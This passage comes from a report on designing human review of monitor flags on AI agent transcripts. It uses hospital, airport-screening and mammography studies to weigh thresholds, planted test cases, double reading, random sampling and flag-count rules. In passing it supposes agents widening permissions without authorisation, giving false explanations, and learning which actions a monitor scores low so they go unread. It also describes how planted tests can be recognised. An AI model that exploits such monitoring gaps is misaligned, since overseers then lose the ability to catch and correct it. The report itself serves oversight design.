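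The past rate removes the ambiguity in the raw score. Eight bad cases in 400 is 2%, so a reviewer who took 0.2 to mean 20% would overestimate the rate tenfold. With so few bad cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 3.9%. Under the costs in the earlier investigation example, investigating is the right choice anywhere in that range, as it is at 20%. But a reviewer may find 2% easy to dismiss, so a more accurate flag could lead to a worse decision unless the reviewer also knows what the company wants done at 2%.

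Obtaining the figure also takes a lot of work. Someone has to check all 400 transcripts, including those reviewers would normally dismiss, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. The company would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the monitor or the agents' tasks changed much.

The two quoted lines let the reviewer compare what the engineer asked for with what the agent did. They come from the transcript, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the monitor's argument or the agent's explanation. The reviewer should still be able to open the full session, because the engineer may have approved the change in a message the flag leaves out.

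The history is the riskiest addition. In the earlier example, a harmless agent would collect about three flags in 300 sessions, so the flag has to give the number of sessions as well, or the three earlier flags may look damning. The three dismissals could also persuade the reviewer to dismiss the fourth flag. Only one of them followed a check of the access logs, so the other two are weak evidence that the agent was innocent. A company could hide the earlier verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, while still showing the earlier flags and any facts that the checks established.

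## Tests of thresholds, planted cases and escalation rules

An AI company can also change the review system by raising the threshold for a flag, planting known bad cases in the queue, or having someone check the first reviewer's decision. Hospitals, airports and cancer-screening programmes have tried versions of all three, though not always in ways that show whether the changes worked.

### Hospitals with fewer alerts

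Turning off alerts that rarely matter can reduce alert fatigue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their drug-interaction alerts to minimize unimportant warnings. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, compared with about 20% in the pooled studies described earlier.

The screening may explain the higher rate, but the study has no figures from before the screening began, and the practices may have differed from other hospitals in other ways. Assessors approved of 68% of a sample of 496 overrides, all by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, compared with 12% in the large outpatient study described earlier. The assessors' criteria may explain this difference as much as the alerts do.

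A hospital that turns off alerts also needs to know what harm they were preventing, which it can roughly estimate from studies of newly introduced alerts. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists, describes a study of eight pairs of drugs that are dangerous together. Pharmacists dispensed these pairs 21.3 times per 10,000 prescriptions in the month before the alerts began and 14.7 times afterwards. In a randomised trial of alerts based on patients' laboratory results, 33% of the targeted prescriptions were inappropriate with the alerts and 49% without them. These alerts dealt with well-defined dangers, so turning off vaguer ones would probably do less harm. But a hospital can't use the override rate alone to decide which alerts are safe to turn off, because an alert that people usually override can still prevent some errors.

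The same trade-off applies to a monitor's threshold. In the earlier example, raising the threshold cuts the queue from 109 flags to about 17, and the number of bad transcripts in it from nine to seven. Reviewers who escalate half of the bad transcripts they see would catch 4.5 on average from the larger queue, and would have to escalate 64% to catch as many from the smaller one. This seems achievable, because they could spend about half an hour on each flag instead of five minutes, but none of these hospital studies measured how much people's judgement improves when a system raises fewer alerts.

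### Planted threats at airports

Airports have tested their staff with planted cases for decades. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of the bags a screener examines. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. Airports use TIP to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback, and measure how many threats they find. In the European Union, screeners who find too few must retrain.

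Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to find out how many images are needed to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Decisions that affect someone's job require at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

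A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described how reliability grew with the number of images. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

If a test with 100 planted cases had a reliability (r₁) of 0.7, a test with 20 would have a reliability of only about 0.32, so about two thirds of the variation in reviewers' scores would be due to chance. An AI company would struggle to collect results on 100 planted cases for each reviewer. If a queue had 50 transcripts a week and 3% were planted, a reviewer who read the whole queue would need more than a year to see 100.

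Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard-deviation increase in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study had found a correlation in one dataset but not in another. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted images. Planted cases therefore seem more useful for comparing reviewers, or for following a team over time, than for estimating how much real misconduct the team would catch.

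The airport's data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate. The system recorded hits and misses on planted images, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score. A company that plants bad transcripts should also count how often reviewers escalate ordinary ones.

These results show that TIP can measure screeners' performance, but they don't show that TIP improves it. The screeners' hit rate rose over the four years, though Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too many times.

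### When reviewers can spot the test

Planted cases lose much of their value if people recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic, either because the threat sat at an odd angle or passed through another object, or because no terrorist would have put it there. In one example, a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

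Suppose reviewers can easily tell that a third of an AI company's planted transcripts are planted, and they escalate all of those. If they escalate 60% of the planted transcripts overall, they are catching only about 40% of the realistic ones.

The company can make planted cases harder to recognise by hiding the misconduct in a complete, messy session, as Anthropic's staff did when they edited real transcripts to include an attack. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which cases they think were planted. If they guess no better than chance, the objection is much weaker. None of the radiologists in the clinic experiment reported recognising an added mammogram, so planted cases can go unrecognised in some settings.

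Even realistic planted cases can give reviewers false reassurance about real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a reviewer worried about a permission change might relax on learning that it wasn't a test. The company could avoid this by waiting until the real cases have been investigated before revealing which cases were planted.

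Planted-case programmes also need maintenance. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of airports had reported no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, TIP had been off for long periods because of software problems with new X-ray machines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had not analysed the results nationally. The TSA had also concluded that pass rates in one of its covert testing programmes were probably higher than screeners' real performance. Local staff had been running those tests, and the agency brought in a contractor to check them. An AI company might want someone outside the review team to choose the planted cases and keep the scores.

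### Bursts of common targets

If 3% of bags contain a planted threat, threats are still rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested what happens when targets become common for short periods. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays, of which 2% contained a target, and got no feedback on their answers. At ten points, the researchers inserted a burst of 40 images. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and participants got feedback on their answers.

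*Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract from the same research group, reports that the bursts reduced the miss rate for rare targets from 45% to 21%, compared with 18% for common targets. At those rates, the bursts would reduce misses from nine to about four in a set of 1,000 images with 20 targets. But false alarms also increased and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts changed only the criterion. They also added 400 images to the 1,000, which is 40% more work.

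Bursts alone had failed in an earlier experiment because participants became strict again as soon as targets became rare. The method worked when participants got feedback only during the bursts. Caruso and colleagues explain that people then use the bursts to estimate how common targets are, and keep expecting more of them. Feedback on every case tends to make people stricter, as described earlier. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested people on checking identity documents, advises against using such feedback as a remedy.

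The bursts in effect make reviewers overestimate the base rate. This can still improve decisions if reviewers have been treating a miss as no worse than a needless escalation when it is actually worse, because the overestimate partly corrects that mistake. Reviewers who already gave each error the right weight would only escalate too often.

Bursts also raised d′ in two later studies, one of cytologists screening for cervical cancer and one of airport screeners. But the bursts' effect on the criterion seems to wear off within a few dozen cases, so someone who reads 50 transcripts a week might need a burst every week. Forty practice transcripts at five minutes each would take over three hours, nearly as long as reading the 50 real ones.

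A simpler remedy is to change the question reviewers answer. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants had to pick out the item most like a target in every display, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this greatly reduced misses of rare targets without training. Reviewers could similarly be required to quote the most suspicious action in each transcript before deciding what to do with it. Nobody could then clear the deployment-script session without looking for its most suspicious action. This is only a proposal, and the benefit may not carry over, because finding an item in a picture is much easier than judging a line in a long transcript.

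### Second readers and arbitration

Many screening programmes have two people read every case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases as a replacement for the second reader. In one version, two young adults searched each image and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images.

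Both hits and false alarms were higher with the planted cases, and there was no convincing gain in d′. The two versions were meant to take equal effort, but in the first experiment people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target in the version with planted cases, and 13.5 seconds in the version without them. So the planted cases seem to have made people search for longer, and an employer would have to pay for the extra time.

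*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* uses records from 99,013 breast screening examinations. Two radiologists read each examination, and the second didn't know the first one's verdict.

| | First reader alone | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 21% | 13% |

The second reader found one extra cancer for about every 1,200 examinations read, and about six healthy women were recalled for each of those cancers. A programme will accept this trade-off if it considers a missed cancer bad enough. An AI company would face a similar choice in deciding whether to have a second person read everything the first reviewer dismissed.

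The company needs a rule for when two reviewers disagree. It could escalate a transcript if either reviewer wants to, only if both do, or if a third reviewer breaks the tie in favour of escalation. The next table applies these rules to the 109 flags in the earlier example. It assumes that each reviewer escalates 90% of bad transcripts and 24% of good ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad transcripts escalated (of 9) | Good transcripts escalated (of 100) | Total readings |
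|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 8.1 | 24 | 109 |
| Escalate if either of two wants to | 8.9 | 42 | 218 |
| Escalate only if both want to | 7.3 | 6 | 218 |
| A third reviewer breaks ties | 8.7 | 15 | about 256 |

The tie-breaking rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it takes more than twice as much reading. The gain would be smaller in practice because reviewers can make the same mistakes. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher misses a rare target, another tends to miss it too. Two reviewers may also believe the same false explanation from an agent.

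*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Two radiologists read each examination, and if at least one flagged it, a consensus decision determined whether to recall the woman. When only one radiologist had been suspicious, 8% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 21% when both had been. These split decisions, the kind a tie-breaker handles, still accounted for 697 of the 3,024 cancers found (23%). A rule that required both radiologists to agree would have missed all 697 at that screening.

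Consensus decisions also sometimes dismissed women who later developed cancer. Of 911 women who developed cancer between screening rounds, 117 had been flagged by a radiologist and then dismissed. Neither reader had flagged 735 of them, so even perfect consensus decisions could have helped only a minority. In a smaller audit, Robinson and Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), reviewed 815 disagreements at one unit. The consensus meetings recalled 38% of the women and found 40 cancers. Disagreement between reviewers is therefore a reason to review a case again, even when most disagreements turn out to be harmless.

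A program can sometimes replace the second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a British study of 28,204 women comparing two radiologists with one radiologist using software that marked suspicious areas. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, about 7 per 1,000 women. The software saved a reader's time but raised the recall rate from 3.4% to 3.9%, or about 140 more women.

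The two methods found 227 cancers between them, but only 170 were found by both. Each missed nearly 30 that the other caught, so a check can help even if it's no more accurate than the person it assists, provided it makes different mistakes.

### Three hundred clean reads

The methods above deal with cases that somebody looks at. A company also has to decide what to do about transcripts that score too low for ordinary review. Suppose there are 10,000 of these a week and reviewers have time to read 300, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each.

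If reviewers read a random 300 of the 10,000 transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can calculate how many bad ones might remain. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 were bad. Each would have a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample therefore rules out more than about 100 bad transcripts at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 50 or 20.

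More generally, if p is the share of bad transcripts and the reviewers read n at random, the chance of finding none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 clean reads, the bound is 1%. To lower it to 0.01%, the reviewers would need about 30,000 clean reads, which would take 100 weeks. By then the company would probably have replaced the model or the monitor, and the early reads would no longer apply.

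This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read, which planted cases can test. If reviewers escalate 12 out of 20 planted cases, the best estimate is that they catch 60% of bad transcripts, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. GovAI wants companies to publish this escalation rate. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would take around 92 planted cases.

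Finding no bad transcripts in a sample is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some of them. If reviewers catch 60% of the bad transcripts they read and find none in a sample of 300, there could still be up to about 170 bad transcripts a week, instead of 100. If they catch only 36%, there could be nearly 280.

### Dismissal, sampling or a second check

The company could dismiss all 10,000, read 300 at random, or run an inexpensive second check on all of them and have people read the 300 that look worst. The second check could be a different model or a program that compares each permission change with the access the task needed.

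No published trial compares these policies on transcripts of AI agents, so the next table uses assumed numbers. Ten of the 10,000 transcripts are bad, and reviewers escalate 60% of the bad ones they read. The second check ranks five of the ten bad transcripts in its top 300, spread evenly through that range. The last row combines the two ways of choosing what to read.

| Policy | Transcripts read each week | Bad ones read | Bad ones escalated |
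|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read 300 at random | 300 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Read the second check's top 300 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Read 200 of its top 300 and 100 others at random | 300 | 3.4 | 2 |

Dismissing everything saves 25 hours a week, but the company would never find out if its monitor started giving low scores to a new kind of misconduct. An agent that had learned which actions get low scores could also repeat them without any risk of a person reading them.

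At this rate, random sampling leads to only one escalation every five or six weeks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless read, as in the theory section, each random read prevents about 0.6 units of loss and adds about 1, so it isn't worthwhile for its catches alone. Random sampling is still useful because it gives an estimate of the misconduct rate that doesn't depend on any monitor, and because an agent can't predict which transcripts people will read.

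If these assumptions are right, the second check catches far more, and each read prevents a loss of about 10 units. The assumption that it finds half of the bad transcripts is doubtful. The first monitor has already given all of these transcripts a low score, so their misconduct is the kind it tends to miss. A second model that looks for the same signs might put only 3% of the bad ones in its top 300, which is no better than choosing at random. A check that uses other information, such as access logs, is more likely to find them. The company could estimate the check's value by planting bad transcripts that the first monitor had scored low.

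A clean result from the second check's top 300 also doesn't bound the rate among the rest, because those 300 aren't a random sample. This is the argument for the mixed policy, which includes 100 random reads a week. One clean week of those reads bounds the rate at only about 3%, but ten clean weeks bound it at about 0.3% if nothing else changes.

Lowering the threshold for ordinary review would be simpler, but it would use up reviewers' attention. In the earlier example, the lower threshold produced about 500 false flags, more than the reviewers could read. Some flags would go unread, and if reviewers tire as they did in Turan's model, they would also read the others less carefully. The company can avoid this by first deciding how many transcripts people can read properly, then choosing which ones. A higher threshold leaves more misconduct unread, however, and the company can only address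 that by using some of the reviewers' limited time to read transcripts that score below the threshold.

### Counting flags across reviewers

Some low scores matter only in combination, as the theory section showed for a hijacked agent. The same is true when a new version of a model starts regularly doing something it shouldn't. Each reviewer may see a few odd permission changes and dismiss them, even though the number of such changes across the company has doubled.

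Suppose a model completes 1,000 comparable sessions a week, and 1% of them, or about ten, normally raise a low-scoring flag for permission changes. The company could set a rule to investigate the model whenever there are 20 or more of these flags in a week, even if reviewers have dismissed every one. If flags occur independently, a harmless model would trigger an investigation by chance in about one week in 290. If the true rate had doubled to 2%, the rule would trigger an investigation within one week about 53% of the time, and within two weeks about 78%.

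A single reviewer would have much more trouble noticing that the rate had doubled. If five people share the flags equally, each normally sees about two a week and would then see about four. But a reviewer who averages two a week will see four or more in about one week in seven by chance, so one week with four flags would be no reason for alarm.

A company that applied the rule to 50 combinations of model and type of flag would get a false alarm about every six weeks, and many more if the flags weren't independent. The agent that repairs deployment scripts every night could trigger the rule on its own. The company could count repeated flags from the same nightly task as one, and compare each model's flag rate with an earlier model's rate on the same tasks. It would need a new baseline whenever the monitor changed.

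When a model breaks the rule, one person should read the 20 transcripts together, ideally before seeing how colleagues judged them. Clinicians who overrode a reminder once usually overrode it again, and a reviewer who first reads 20 earlier dismissals might likewise repeat them. The transcripts may show that the agent has started to widen permissions whenever a script fails, or that a software update now requires wider permissions.

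Nobody appears to have tested this proposed rule on AI agents either. It would work best for frequent, minor misconduct. A model that misused its access once in 10,000 sessions would add only one flag every ten weeks to the usual ten a week, so the company could catch it only if a reviewer took that one flag seriously.
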